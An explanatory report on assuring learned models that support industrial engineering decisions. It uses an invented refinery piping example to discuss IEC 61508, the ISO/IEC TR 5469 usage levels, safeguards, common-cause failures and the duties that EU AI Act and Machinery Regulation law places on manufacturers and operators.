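# Assurance of industrial AI: traceability, predictability and responsibility when learned models support engineering decisions

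## What assurance asks of a learned model in engineering work

Assurance of industrial AI is the practice of showing, with evidence, that a learned model is fit for a stated engineering use, and of deciding beforehand who is responsible if it is not. A learned model is software whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers use such models to estimate wear, choose inspection dates, tune plants, inspect parts and draft calculations. *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI* (Hafver, 2025), a talk for the Norwegian risk-management company DNV, defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved", a definition taken from the international standard ISO 15026-1.

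Assurance depends heavily on making a claim specific enough to test, such as "The model estimates the wall thickness of steel pipe in this unit to within half a millimetre, and an engineer checks the estimate before anyone postpones an inspection." "The model is accurate" is too vague to justify or refute. The more specific claim also covers a person and a procedure as well as software. Hafver separates testing the AI from testing the system that contains it for the same reason. A model can do well on its own test data and still feed a maintenance system that attaches the output to the wrong pipe.

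### What learned models do in industry

The Norwegian energy company Equinor (2026) monitors more than 700 rotating machines through 24,000 sensors and uses learned models to predict failures and maintenance needs. The company says this monitoring has been worth USD 120 million since 2020. Another tool generates thousands of alternative plans for wells and fields, and specialists choose among the best. For the third phase of the Johan Sverdrup oil field, the tool found a solution that nobody had considered, which Equinor credits with saving the partners USD 12 million. Employees also have chatbots and AI agents, but the models that work on operational data are mostly what the company calls "traditional" machine learning.

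In decision support, a learned model informs or recommends, and a person or a separate system decides. A maintenance planner who distrusts a warning about a compressor can send someone to inspect it.

Direct control removes that pause. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, the automation supplier Yokogawa (2025) put into service several AI agents that directly adjust the acid gas removal unit. Yokogawa trained them on a simulator of the plant by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error against a score. After evaluating them, it introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions stayed available. Early results were 10% to 15% less use of amine (the chemical that absorbs the acid gas) and steam, about 5% less use of power, and much less manual intervention by control-room operators. Yokogawa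 was still evaluating the installation when it published these figures.

Both accounts come from companies reporting their own successes, and neither gives an error rate. Equinor reports the money saved but not the failures its models missed, and Yokogawa gives figures for steam but not for bad control moves. The accounts are therefore good evidence that such models are in use, but weak evidence of how far to trust them.

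Direct control also seems to be the rarer arrangement, at least in research. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on digital twins, computer models that follow a physical asset through live data and feed decisions back to it. It cites a survey by Kreuzer and colleagues in which fewer than 10% of the studies demonstrated any feedback from the model to the physical system. It uses the term "digital shadow" for a system in which data flow automatically from plant to model but a person has to carry the result back.

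### An invented example: inspection dates for refinery piping

The refinery in this example and its numbers are invented. Its steel process pipes corrode from the inside. The nominal wall thickness, that of a new pipe, is 9.5 mm and the minimum allowed is 6.0 mm, so the wall can lose 3.5 mm before the refinery must repair or replace the pipe. Inspectors measure the wall with ultrasound at marked points, but these cover very little of the kilometres of pipe.

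A developer trains a model on past inspection readings and process data, such as temperature and flow, to estimate current wall thickness, and supplies it as a product. An integrator links the model to the maintenance system. The refinery, as the operator, runs it. A signing engineer, the named professional who approves the decision and is answerable for it, sets the next inspection date.

The arithmetic that follows the estimate is ordinary:

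remaining life = (estimated thickness − minimum thickness) ÷ corrosion rate

Engineers commonly schedule the next measurement no later than halfway through the remaining life, or at a fixed maximum interval if that comes sooner. Suppose the model estimates a pipe's wall at 8.0 mm, and the pipe loses 0.2 mm a year. With a minimum thickness of 6.0 mm, the remaining life is (8.0 − 6.0) ÷ 0.2 = 10 years, so the engineer schedules the inspection in five. If the wall is really 7.0 mm, it will reach the minimum in five years, when the inspection is due. The one-millimetre error uses up the whole margin, even though the engineer applied the formula correctly.

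A model's error has no immediate effect, but it can lead an engineer to approve a date that results in a leak years later. Decision support can therefore cause harm even though a person stands between the model and the plant. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to functional safety (IEC, 2004) lists "an information-based decision support tool where erroneous results affect safety" among its examples of safety-related systems.

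### How engineers justify conventional equipment

The guide introduces IEC 61508, the general standard for safety systems built from electrics, electronics and software. The second edition is in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third. The guide's worked example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which a worker lifts to clean the blade.

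Engineers begin with the hazard, here a hand touching a moving blade. They analyze it and derive the requirement that when the cover lifts by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. This is a safety function, which is meant to prevent or reduce harm.

A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, based on how severe the injury could be, from a bruise to an amputation, and how often the worker lifts the cover, from once a month to many times a day. IEC 61508 expresses the required dependability as a safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1, the lowest, to SIL 4. Each level limits how often the function may fail dangerously, and very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate by testing. IEC gives the blade cover SIL 2. The level applies to the function and therefore to everything that performs it: the switch, circuit,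 contactors, motor and brake, and in other systems any critical action by a human operator. If one system performs several safety functions without enough separation between them, the strictest level applies to the whole system.

Design starts only then. In verification, engineers compare the design and the finished machine with the written requirement. They read the wiring diagram and any code, lift the cover 5 mm and time how long the blade takes to stop. Validation checks the requirement itself in the place of use, because a one-second stop does not protect a worker who can reach the blade in half a second. Finally, someone with the authority to refuse approval examines the evidence and signs. The work continues after the signature, since the standard also covers operation, maintenance, modification and disposal.

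IEC wants engineers to determine the safety requirements fully before they design anything. *Out of control* (2003), a study of control-system incidents by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), offers some evidence for this approach. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes of the 34 incidents as inadequate specification (44%), changes after commissioning (20%), design and implementation (15%), operation and maintenance (15%), and installation (6%). The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, although HSE considered its lessons still valid in 2003. Still, specification and later changes together account for nearly two thirds of the incidents, and those are two of the places where learned models cause the most trouble.

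### Where a learned model breaks the sequence

Using a learned model to estimate wall thickness does not change the hazard analysis, because a leak of hot hydrocarbon has the same consequences whether a person or a model made the estimate. The decision also still needs a signature. The difficulty lies in the steps between the hazard analysis and the signature.

The refinery's engineers can write a requirement such as "estimate wall thickness to within 0.5 mm", but they cannot write down exactly how thickness depends on temperature, flow, chemistry and steel, or they would have programmed the formula. The developer instead supplies examples, which largely determine what the model will do with each kind of pipe. If nearly all the readings come from straight pipe, nobody has specified what the model should do at elbows, but no document has a blank where that requirement should be. A reviewer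 would have to notice the missing data, which is harder than noticing a missing paragraph.

Code review loses most of its value too. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2026) contrasts AI built from explicit rules, which is often more transparent and easier to verify, with AI that learns, which usually copes better with scale. The program that runs a neural network is fairly short and much the same from one network to the next. It multiplies inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and combines the results. A reviewer can confirm that the multiplication is correct and still learn almost nothing about whether the estimate for a given elbow is correct. Explicit rules avoid this problem, but only where experts can state them. For DAISY, a hospital emergency triage assistant and one of the report's case studies, the developers had clinicians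 specify the rules so that staff could examine the reasoning behind a suggestion.

This contrast is a matter of degree. The IEC acknowledged in 2004 that with complex programmable systems it is impossible in practice to determine every failure mode or test all possible behaviour. Engineers check conventional systems by both reading and testing them. Reading a learned model reveals little, so they must rely more on testing, and a test is only as good as its resemblance to the plant. Farrell and colleagues describe an autonomous arm for catching space debris that appeared to meet some requirements in simulation, until trials on a physical testbed exposed the limits of the hardware. Anyone who trains a controller on a simulator, as Yokogawa did for Fadhili, faces the same gap between simulation and physical equipment.

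Updates to a learned model are also harder to retest than changes to ordinary code. When a programmer changes one line of code, colleagues can usually work out which functions use that line and retest those, but retraining can change every weight at once. If the developer adds new readings from one refinery unit and retrains the piping model, estimates for pipes in a different unit can change too, and some can get worse even if average accuracy improves. The test results that the signing engineer relied on came from the previous model, so they may not hold for the retrained one.

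DNV's position paper *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* concludes that one-time assessment cannot manage such risks and that assurance has to become continuous. DNV sells assurance, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning does not depend on DNV's authority. Hafver adds that responsibilities are spread over several parties. In the piping example, the developer may release an update, the integrator may install it, and the signing engineer may hear of it only afterwards, or not at all.

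### Four properties that come apart

People who ask for "trustworthy" AI tend to want several different things. Four of them need separate definitions because people regularly present evidence for one as evidence for another.

- Explainability is how far a person can find out why the model gave an output, in terms useful for that person's task.
- Predictability is how tightly engineers can bound a model's errors in advance, and whether the model signals when the bound no longer holds.
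- Traceability is the ability to reconstruct which data, model version, settings and people led to a decision.
- Accountability is the duty of an identified party to answer for a decision, backed by the authority to change it.

An accident that involved no learned model illustrates the difference between explainability and predictability. On 21 June 2019, a pipe elbow ruptured at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery and released propane and toxic hydrofluoric acid. The fire and explosions caused an estimated USD 750 million of property damage and slightly injured five workers. CSB (2022), the US agency that investigates chemical accidents, found that the elbow had thinned from 0.322 inch (8.2 mm) to 0.011 inch (0.3 mm). The company's default threshold for replacing pipe was 0.180 inch (4.6 mm).

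That stretch of piping had 141 measuring points, none of them on the elbow. The reasoning behind the original points was easy to explain. In 1973 the inspection group assumed the pipes were corroding uniformly, so a representative set of points could stand for the rest. Later owners added more points. But the elbow's steel contained far more nickel and copper than that of its neighbours, and such steel corrodes faster in hydrofluoric acid. The adjacent components that the CSB tested were not thin, so measuring them could not have revealed the problem at the elbow. A model fitted to those 141 points would very probably have missed it too.

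In the other pairs, too, the invented refinery can have one property without the other. Suppose it logs every input, model version, output and approval. An engineer can then reproduce last March's estimate of 7.1 mm exactly and still not know why the figure was not 8.1, so the estimate is traceable but not explainable. Or suppose the model's estimates have been checked for years and were all accurate to within half a millimetre, and it flags any pipe unlike those in its training data, but the integrator overwrites each old version with the new one. The model is then predictable but not traceable, because after a leak nobody can establish which version produced the inspection date.

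Software cannot supply accountability. A signing engineer with full power to refuse a date may approve it on the strength of the model's test record, and answer for it without being able to say why the model gave that number. This is acceptable; few people who rely on an ultrasonic gauge could explain its signal processing. But if the same model writes dates straight into the maintenance system overnight, no one has approved them, even though its errors are as tightly bounded as before. A log does not fix this by itself. It may record that a technician pressed "accept", but if the technician had no authority to change the date, nobody at the refinery can answer for the decision.

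## Choosing the model's role and the safeguards around it

Before anyone tests a learned model, the engineers who want it have to decide what it may do and what will prevent harm when it is wrong. The invented refinery could let its thickness model suggest an inspection date for a signing engineer to approve, write the date straight into the maintenance system, or cut the flow through any pipe it estimates to be thin. The model would make the same errors in each role, but a different number of other things would have to fail before someone got hurt.

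A safeguard is a separate check, limit or shutdown that prevents harm when the model is wrong. A fallback is what the refinery has declared in advance it will do if the model gives no output, or gives one that nobody accepts. Inherently safe design is better protection than either, and IEC 61508 puts it first, followed by protective devices and then information for users. If the refinery replaced its fastest-corroding pipes with a more resistant steel, a one-millimetre error would matter much less.

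### How ISO and the IEC sort uses of AI

The main international guidance on AI in safety systems is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC, which engineers call TR 5469. It is a technical report, so it informs developers but sets no requirements. India has adopted the same text as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The mature functional-safety standards did not cover AI, and some forbade it. According to *AI at work* (2021), a 2020 ISO/IEC overview of trustworthy AI dealt with safety-critical functions only by referring to classic devices such as light barriers.

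TR 5469 covers three cases, which a factory press can illustrate:

- AI inside a safety function. A camera model recognises a hand and stops the press.
- A conventional safety function around AI-controlled equipment. A model runs the press, and a light curtain with its own relay stops it.
- AI as a tool for developing a safety function. A model drafts the stopping logic, and engineers install it as ordinary code.

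The evidence required depends on the model's role. If the safeguard is a camera that relies on a model, someone has to show that the model recognises hands in gloves, in poor light and at odd angles. If the safeguard is a light curtain, engineers have to show that the curtain works, which they have done for decades. If a model drafted the logic, engineers can read and test the finished code, though AI-produced work needs its own acceptance rules.

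ISO/IEC TR 5469 then assigns each use a level. The examples in this table are invented, except the one for Level C, which follows an example in TR 5469.

| Usage level | Place of the AI | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make the system's decisions automatically | A model trips a compressor |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, without automated decisions | A model diagnoses a failing sensor in the shutdown system |
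| B1 | Only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model drafts logic that closes valves |
| B2 | Only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | A model helps to design a diagnostic display |
| C | Outside the safety function, with a possible indirect effect on it | A model's advice changes how often the shutdown has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because engineers have segregated the two | A model forecasts energy use on an isolated computer |

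The technology class describes how well existing methods work for the AI itself. In Class I, developers can build and review the AI under existing functional-safety standards. In Class II, they cannot fully do so, but they can identify additional methods that close the gap. In Class III, no such methods are known. One product can contain components of different classes; for example, the C++ libraries that run a neural network can be Class I while the network itself is Class II or III.

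Level and class determine what the developer must do. For a Class I component, the existing standards apply at every level. For Class II at Levels A1 to C, the developer must assemble what TR 5469 calls an "appropriate set of requirements" from the existing standards and additional verification and validation. For Class III at those levels, ISO and the IEC knew of no adequate methods in 2024. At Level D, existing risk-reduction concepts are enough for every class. Level D is also the only level at which the scheme allows the model to keep learning while in use.

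Developers therefore have a lot to gain from claiming Level D. Level C would be a more honest claim for the refinery's thickness model, even though the model runs on an office computer far from any valve. An inspection date set too late makes a leak more likely, and every leak is a demand on the gas detectors and isolation valves. ISO and the IEC give, as their example of Level C, an AI technique that changes the demand rate on a safety system. The level applies to the refinery only by analogy, because the scheme concerns electronic safety systems and an inspection programme is not one. If the model is a neural network, it is probably Class II, and the refinery needs extra evidence.

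A simpler model could change the class. Suppose the developer replaced the network with a formula in which two fitted constants relate corrosion rate to temperature and flow. Corrosion engineers could compare the constants with known chemistry. Under TR 5469, a model can be treated as Class I once engineers have analysed and verified its learned parameters in this way. The formula might well be less accurate than the network, and the refinery would have to weigh any loss of accuracy against the easier verification.

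### A claim to Level D

A recent application shows how hard it is to separate C from D. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a warning system for bunkering, the transfer of compressed hydrogen from shore to a ship's tank. One model estimates the size of a leak from early sensor readings. Another forecasts how the gas will spread, with confidence bounds, so that people in the control room can act early. A separate emergency shutdown, which runs on conventional logic, closes the valves when hydrogen reaches the lower flammability limit, about 4% in air.

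Flehmig and colleagues assign the forecasts to Level D because the shutdown works whatever the models predict. That independence is the most important property of the design, but the forecasts still look like Level C by ISO and the IEC's own example, because they can change the demand rate on the shutdown. They are meant to lower it by helping control-room operators deal with a leak before the shutdown has to act, but a falsely reassuring forecast could raise it. The level matters because the paper treats online updating of the models as an option that Level D allows.

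The test data are another reason for caution, because they came from experiments in an open-ended rectangular channel. No open data exist for the relevant space inside a ship. The concentration forecasts had an average error of about 0.018. If that is a fraction of the gas volume, it is nearly half the flammability limit. Such forecasts could still help a control-room operator decide to ventilate early, but they would be a poor replacement for the shutdown.

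### What the scheme leaves out

While TR 5469 was still a draft, the German commission for occupational health and safety and standardization (KAN) published *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a critique by André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, researchers at the occupational-safety institute IFA. They object that the usage levels take no account of the actual risk of the whole system and its application. A model that trips a pump carrying cooling water and one that trips a pump carrying hydrofluoric acid would both be at Level A1.

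Steimers and Bömer also objected to how the draft classified AI. It sorted AI by whether it complies with existing or future functional-safety standards, but the report was written because those standards did not deal with AI. They wanted to base the classes on features of the technology, such as whether anyone can describe a deep network completely. They thought the draft's own chapter on risk factors would be a better tool for classifying AI, and they praised the draft for the risks and countermeasures it collected.

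The published TR 5469 answers part of this, though ISO and the IEC do not present it as a reply. In a note on the usage levels, TR 5469 describes the chapter's risk factors, including automation, transparency and the complexity of the environment, as highly relevant to classification. It also states that the level of functional safety a system needs does not depend on whether it uses AI. A developer is therefore supposed to do the ordinary hazard analysis, derive the safety integrity level from it, and use the AI classification only to choose methods.

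Used that way, the scheme is defensible. But someone who reads only the table could mistake "Level C, Class II" for a measure of risk. For the refinery, the risk comes from what is in the pipe, how hot it is and who works nearby. The usage level also has no legal force, and EU law has a separate test for whether a model is a safety component.

### The standards still to come

ISO and the IEC are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440, which can set requirements. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*, which contains the requirements, was registered as a project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British standards body, lists the same three cases for it as in TR 5469 and adds that the document will also consider how security threats can affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence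 — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* gives examples of application. Voting and comments on its committee draft, an early stage at which national bodies can still ask for large changes, closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described TS 22440 as a committee draft.

The third edition of IEC 61508, expected in early 2027, may not cover AI. Steimers and Bömer told KAN readers that the revision made no provision for it at the time of writing, though Egawa and Mariani (2022), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, report that ISO and the IEC developed TR 5469 in liaison with an AI task force from the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508. For now, an engineer who wants to put a learned model inside a safety function can consult TR 5469, a technical report, but has no finished international standard from this series to comply with.

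### Aviation's levels of AI

In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels by how people and software divide the work. Level 1 AI assists a person, either by adding to what they can perceive (1A) or by helping them choose what to do (1B). Level 2 is teaming. At 2A, the human and the AI cooperate on tasks that the designers divided between them in advance, and at 2B they can also redivide the tasks as the situation changes. Level 3 is advanced automation, which a person can override (3A) or cannot (3B). The guidance gives detailed objectives only for Levels 1 and 2.

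EASA's levels measure a model's authority, while the ISO/IEC levels measure how close it is to the safety function, and an engineer needs to know both. The refinery's model is at EASA Level 1B while it suggests dates to an engineer. If it wrote them into the maintenance system itself, its EASA level would rise, but its ISO/IEC level would still be C because its relation to the gas detectors would not have changed. A diagnostic model inside a shutdown system may only assist a technician and still be at ISO/IEC Level A2. EASA also adjusts its objectives to how critical the application is, so KAN's main objection does not apply to EASA's approach.

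### Limits, shutdowns and simpler controllers

Classifying a model does not make it more reliable. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that the rest of the system must compensate for gaps in the evidence about the model. They contrast "safe AI", where developers try to make the model itself trustworthy, with "safe use of AI", where engineers treat it as an untrusted black box and check or guard it from outside. Their reason is that engineers know exactly how traditional software works but lack that knowledge of learned models. Engineers should derive the required dependability from the purpose and hazards of the whole system, and ensure that no single failure can cause an accident.

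Bloomfield and Rushby's short position paper presents no measurements. Its central advice agrees with TR 5469, in which ISO and the IEC prefer an architecture that tolerates failures to one that relies only on better AI. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this advice is limited because some outputs are hard to check without more AI. For example, if a model searches camera images for cracks, a conventional program may be unable to tell whether it missed one. They want such AI checkers to be diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor.

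The simplest safeguard is a fixed limit on the output, which engineers can set without knowing how the model works. Suppose the refinery adds a rule that any inspection date based on the model must be within three years. The pipe that the model estimates at 8.0 mm, but which is really 7.0 mm, will then still be 6.4 mm thick when the inspector arrives, rather than at the 6.0 mm minimum.

One drawback of the limit is that pipes that really are 8.0 mm thick also get inspected every three years instead of five. If the refinery made the limit much tighter, the rule would set nearly every date and the model would be pointless. TR 5469 similarly warns that simple limits in control systems can leave the AI merely imitating the limiter. A fixed limit also protects only against errors that its author considered. For example, if the pipe is losing 0.4 mm a year, a 7.0 mm wall reaches the minimum in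 two and a half years, before the three-year inspection.

An independent conventional shutdown monitors the plant and does not use the model's output. In the hydrogen design, it closes the valves at the flammability limit whether the forecast was right, wrong or missing. Yokogawa likewise kept the plant's safety functions available when it connected its AI agents at Fadhili. Engineers can assess such a shutdown without examining the model, using IEC 61508 or, in a refinery, IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industry.

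A shutdown usually acts late, though. The refinery's gas detectors can make a fire less likely, but they respond only after the pipe has leaked. The refinery also needs a safeguard that acts earlier, such as a programme of ultrasonic measurements at places the model did not choose.

The Simplex design keeps the plant running by switching between two controllers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) summarises it as a verified baseline controller that overrides an advanced one when the plant risks leaving its safe envelope. The advanced controller can be a learned model, which may save more energy, but only the simpler baseline controller and the switch have to meet the strict standard of proof.

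The hard part is choosing when to switch from the learned controller to the simple one. Suppose a reactor must stay below 200 °C, its temperature climbs by 2 °C a minute in the worst case, and the simple controller needs five minutes to stop the climb. The temperature can rise another 10 °C after the switch, so the switch has to happen at 190 °C at the latest. If the thermometer can read 3 °C too low, the threshold falls to 187 °C. The learned controller then can't run at 192 °C, even if that temperature gives the best yield.

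A valve setting that is safe in a cool reactor may be dangerous in one that is already heating up, so a limit on the model's output alone is not enough. TR 5469 describes control methods, such as barrier functions, that calculate the states from which a plant can still recover. These methods require knowledge of the plant's worst-case behaviour, and their results tend to be conservative.

### A second channel, or a person

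A diverse second channel makes the same estimate in a different way, and a voter then compares the results or chooses the safer one. Egawa and Mariani list ways to make channels differ: separate teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and hardware, or another kind of AI. They describe this redundancy as the remaining option when engineers know neither safe limits nor a safe back-up.

The refinery could pair its network with the simpler corrosion formula and always use the lower thickness estimate. If the network gives 8.0 mm and the formula 7.4 mm, the estimated remaining life falls from ten years to seven, and the inspection moves to three and a half years from now. By then the real wall, now 7.0 mm thick, would have thinned to 6.3 mm, still above the minimum. The 0.6 mm gap between the estimates is also a reason to measure the pipe now.

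Voting among channels helps only if they make different mistakes, so two networks with the same training data would be much less useful. At the Philadelphia refinery, none of the 141 measuring points was on the elbow that ruptured. Five networks fitted to those points could all have predicted a thick wall there. No single number establishes that channels make different mistakes, and ISO and the IEC note that researchers measure diversity in many ways.

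In the last arrangement, decision support, the model only gives advice. This gives the model the least authority, but the person is a safeguard only if they can notice an error, have time to act and are free to refuse. TR 5469 warns that human oversight sometimes fails to reduce risk enough and can add new risks. It gives the example of a driver who takes over from an automated car because they do not see black ice and do not understand why the car is going so slowly.

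Flehmig and colleagues give the person more support. One component checks the format and range of incoming sensor data, and another monitors the models for unfamiliar inputs and unusual internal behaviour. This second component reports to the control-room operator, who can override the forecast. The refinery's signing engineer needs something similar, such as the last measured thickness and its date next to the model's estimate, because an estimate of 8.0 mm on its own gives no reason to suspect that the thickness could be 7.0 mm.

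### What a shared sensor costs

The benefit of any safeguard depends on how often it fails at the same moment as the model:

remaining error rate = (rate at which the model is wrong) × (share of those errors that the safeguard misses)

Suppose a model is dangerously wrong in 2% of demands, where a demand is one occasion on which someone relies on it. An independent safeguard misses 1% of these errors. A dangerous error therefore gets past the safeguard in 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02%, of demands. In 10,000 demands, the model is dangerously wrong 200 times and the safeguard misses two of those errors.

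Now suppose that the safeguard reads the same sensor as the model. A wrong reading can then cause both to fail, which safety engineers call a common-cause failure. If the safeguard misses 20% of the model's errors as a result, errors get through on 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004, or 0.4%, of demands. That is 40 errors in 10,000 demands, twenty times as many as before.

Testing the model and the safeguard separately would not reveal the problem. The model would still be wrong in 2% of demands, and a bench test of the safeguard with a working sensor would still give a 1% miss rate. Multiplying these two correct figures would give a combined failure rate of 0.02%, which is wrong by a factor of twenty.

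Even a few shared faults can make a safeguard much less effective. If a sensor fault causes about 19% of the model's errors and always stops the safeguard from catching them, a safeguard that misses 1% of the other errors misses about 20% overall. With a model that is wrong 2% of the time, the error rate after the safeguard is then 0.40%. Improving the safeguard's logic so that it misses only 0.5% of the other errors lowers that rate to about 0.39%. Giving the safeguard a separate sensor could bring it most of the way back to 0.02%, the rate without shared faults. External safeguards don't justify accepting a poor model, because a better model helps in either case. If the model is wrong half as often and its errors keep the same mix of causes, half as many errors get through.

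The refinery could try to measure the shared failures directly. To show with 95% confidence that the safeguard misses less than 1% of the model's errors, it would need about 300 such errors without a single miss. If 2% of estimates are wrong, that takes about 15,000 estimates, or five years at 3,000 a year. Engineers can speed this up by deliberately feeding in false readings, but this tests only the faults they have thought of. Tracing which sensors, data, software and power supplies the model and safeguard share is quicker and should come first.

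In the hydrogen design by Flehmig and colleagues, the forecasts and the emergency shutdown use the same inputs. If a sensor reads too low, the forecast may look harmless and the valves may stay open. The AI does not make the shutdown worse, because the shutdown would depend on the same sensor without it. But the forecast and the shutdown are not independent barriers against a leak that the sensors do not detect.

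### Needless shutdowns and plants that cannot stop

A safeguard can also reject correct outputs. Suppose the independent safeguard in the example rejects 5% of them. In 10,000 demands, the model is right 9,800 times, so the safeguard raises 490 false alarms. It also catches 198 real errors, so about 71% of its alarms are false. People who learn this from experience will be tempted to switch the safeguard off.

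False alarms can lead operators to bypass a safeguard, which lets more of the model's errors through. Suppose a model makes 200 errors in 10,000 demands and the safeguard catches 99% of them. Two errors remain, a rate of 0.02%. If operators bypass the safeguard for a tenth of the demands, about 20 errors go unchecked, and the safeguard misses about two of the other 180. The remaining error rate rises to nearly 0.22%, eleven times higher, although the safeguard works as designed whenever it is on. Engineers should therefore set maximum rates for both false alarms and misses, and require someone with authority to approve each bypass.

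Emergency shutdowns are expensive and disruptive, which adds to the temptation and is why Flehmig and colleagues want early warnings. They also note that faults in their monitoring may trigger unnecessary action without compromising safety. That holds for a single false alarm in their design, because the shutdown is independent of the monitoring. It would not hold for long in a plant where each false alarm stopped production.

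Cutting the power is a safe fallback for a press, but not for an aircraft in flight or for some chemical reactions, which need cooling after the feed has stopped. Where stopping is dangerous, engineers need a simpler controller that can hold the plant steady, or enough redundant equipment and reserve energy to keep operating after a fault. If they have neither, the sensible choice is to have the model advise rather than control the plant directly.

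The refinery's inspection programme has no safe stop either. If a monitor rejects the model's estimate and leaves the inspection date blank, the pipe keeps losing 0.2 mm a year, so the fallback has to be another date. For each pipe, the refinery's engineers can calculate this date from the last ultrasonic reading and a deliberately high corrosion rate, and store it before the model goes into use. If nobody has ever measured the pipe, the fallback is to send an inspector immediately.

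## What the law requires of manufacturers, integrators and operators

Once a company has chosen a role for its model, its legal duties in the European Union depend on whether the model is part of a regulated product, whether it is a safety component, and who counts as its manufacturer or provider. Who pays after an accident depends on a separate body of law.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 8 July, amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act's heaviest duties apply to AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. The Omnibus postpones those duties, rewrites the definition of a safety component, and removes machinery from the direct scope of most of the Act.

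| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | National laws under the new Product Liability Directive |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including safety components of some critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in other regulated products, such as lifts and pressure equipment; also the deadline for AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation |

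The Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on a single date, with no period in which manufacturers can choose between the two, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

### Is the model part of a regulated product?

Annex I of the AI Act lists the product laws that can make an AI system high-risk. For products covered by Section A, such as lifts and pressure equipment, the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. For those covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft, only a few of the Act's articles apply, and the remaining requirements have to come from the product law. The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. It also required the European Commission to add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission makes under powers given to it by the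 legislators.

Annex III provides a second route to high-risk status by listing uses instead of products. One entry covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The invented piping model probably falls outside both routes. The refinery bought it separately from its pipes, so it is not a component of pressure equipment placed on the market, and Annex III does not list oil refining. Annex III does list gas supply, so if a gas network used the same model on its mains, the network and the developer would have to ask whether the model is a safety component. The recitals of the original AI Act, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give systems for monitoring water pressure as an example of a safety component, and monitoring pipe walls is fairly similar.

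A camera model that detects people and stops a press is easier to classify. The press is machinery, so the model belongs in Section B.

### Is it a safety component?

Under the new definition, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure endangers them. On the product route, the AI is then high-risk if the product must also undergo third-party conformity assessment.

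In recital 7, the European Parliament and Council exclude AI intended solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety. The new Article 6(1a) contains a similar exclusion, but Article 6(1b) overrides it for any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. Because the articles are binding and recitals only help courts interpret them, a developer who reads only recital 7 could wrongly conclude that a system is excluded.

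The person detector qualifies by its purpose alone, which is to keep the press from crushing someone. Its supplier could not change this by selling it as "automation", even if the same camera also counted finished parts.

The gas network's piping model is harder to classify. The provider determines the intended purpose and might describe the model as a tool for optimising inspection budgets, a description that Recital 7 would support. The override supports the opposite conclusion, because an estimate that is too high could delay an inspection until the pipe is dangerously thin. The developer could reply that the error alone endangers nobody, since corrosion takes years and a signing engineer approves the inspection date.

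The articles do not settle how direct the danger must be. The developer's reply is reasonable if the engineer also has recent ultrasonic readings from places the model did not choose. It is much weaker if the model's estimate is the only information about the pipe, because the engineer could not then notice the error. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, reports that the Commission's AI Office is preparing guidelines on classification, which may reduce the uncertainty.

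The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines "safety component" more narrowly than the AI Act does. The component can be physical or digital, including software, but it must be "independently placed on the market" and the machine must be able to run without it. A detector that a supplier sells separately therefore qualifies. If a press manufacturer builds the same detector into its own press, the detector is not a safety component under the Machinery Regulation, although it can still be one under the AI Act.

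### When a safety system is "self-evolving"

The Machinery Regulation covers both kinds of detector in its own Annex I, whose Part A lists the machinery subject to the strictest assessment. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* quotes the two relevant entries. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The other covers machines with such systems built in, but applies only to those systems. For everything in Part A, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products.

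It is unclear whether "self-evolving" covers a network that the developer trained once and then froze. Read literally, the term excludes such a network because its behaviour no longer changes. If the term instead refers to how the behaviour arose, it covers nearly every learned detector. Four European machinery associations complained about such uncertainty in their *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (2025). An official guide to the Machinery Regulation was still in preparation in April 2026, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), and it will not be binding.

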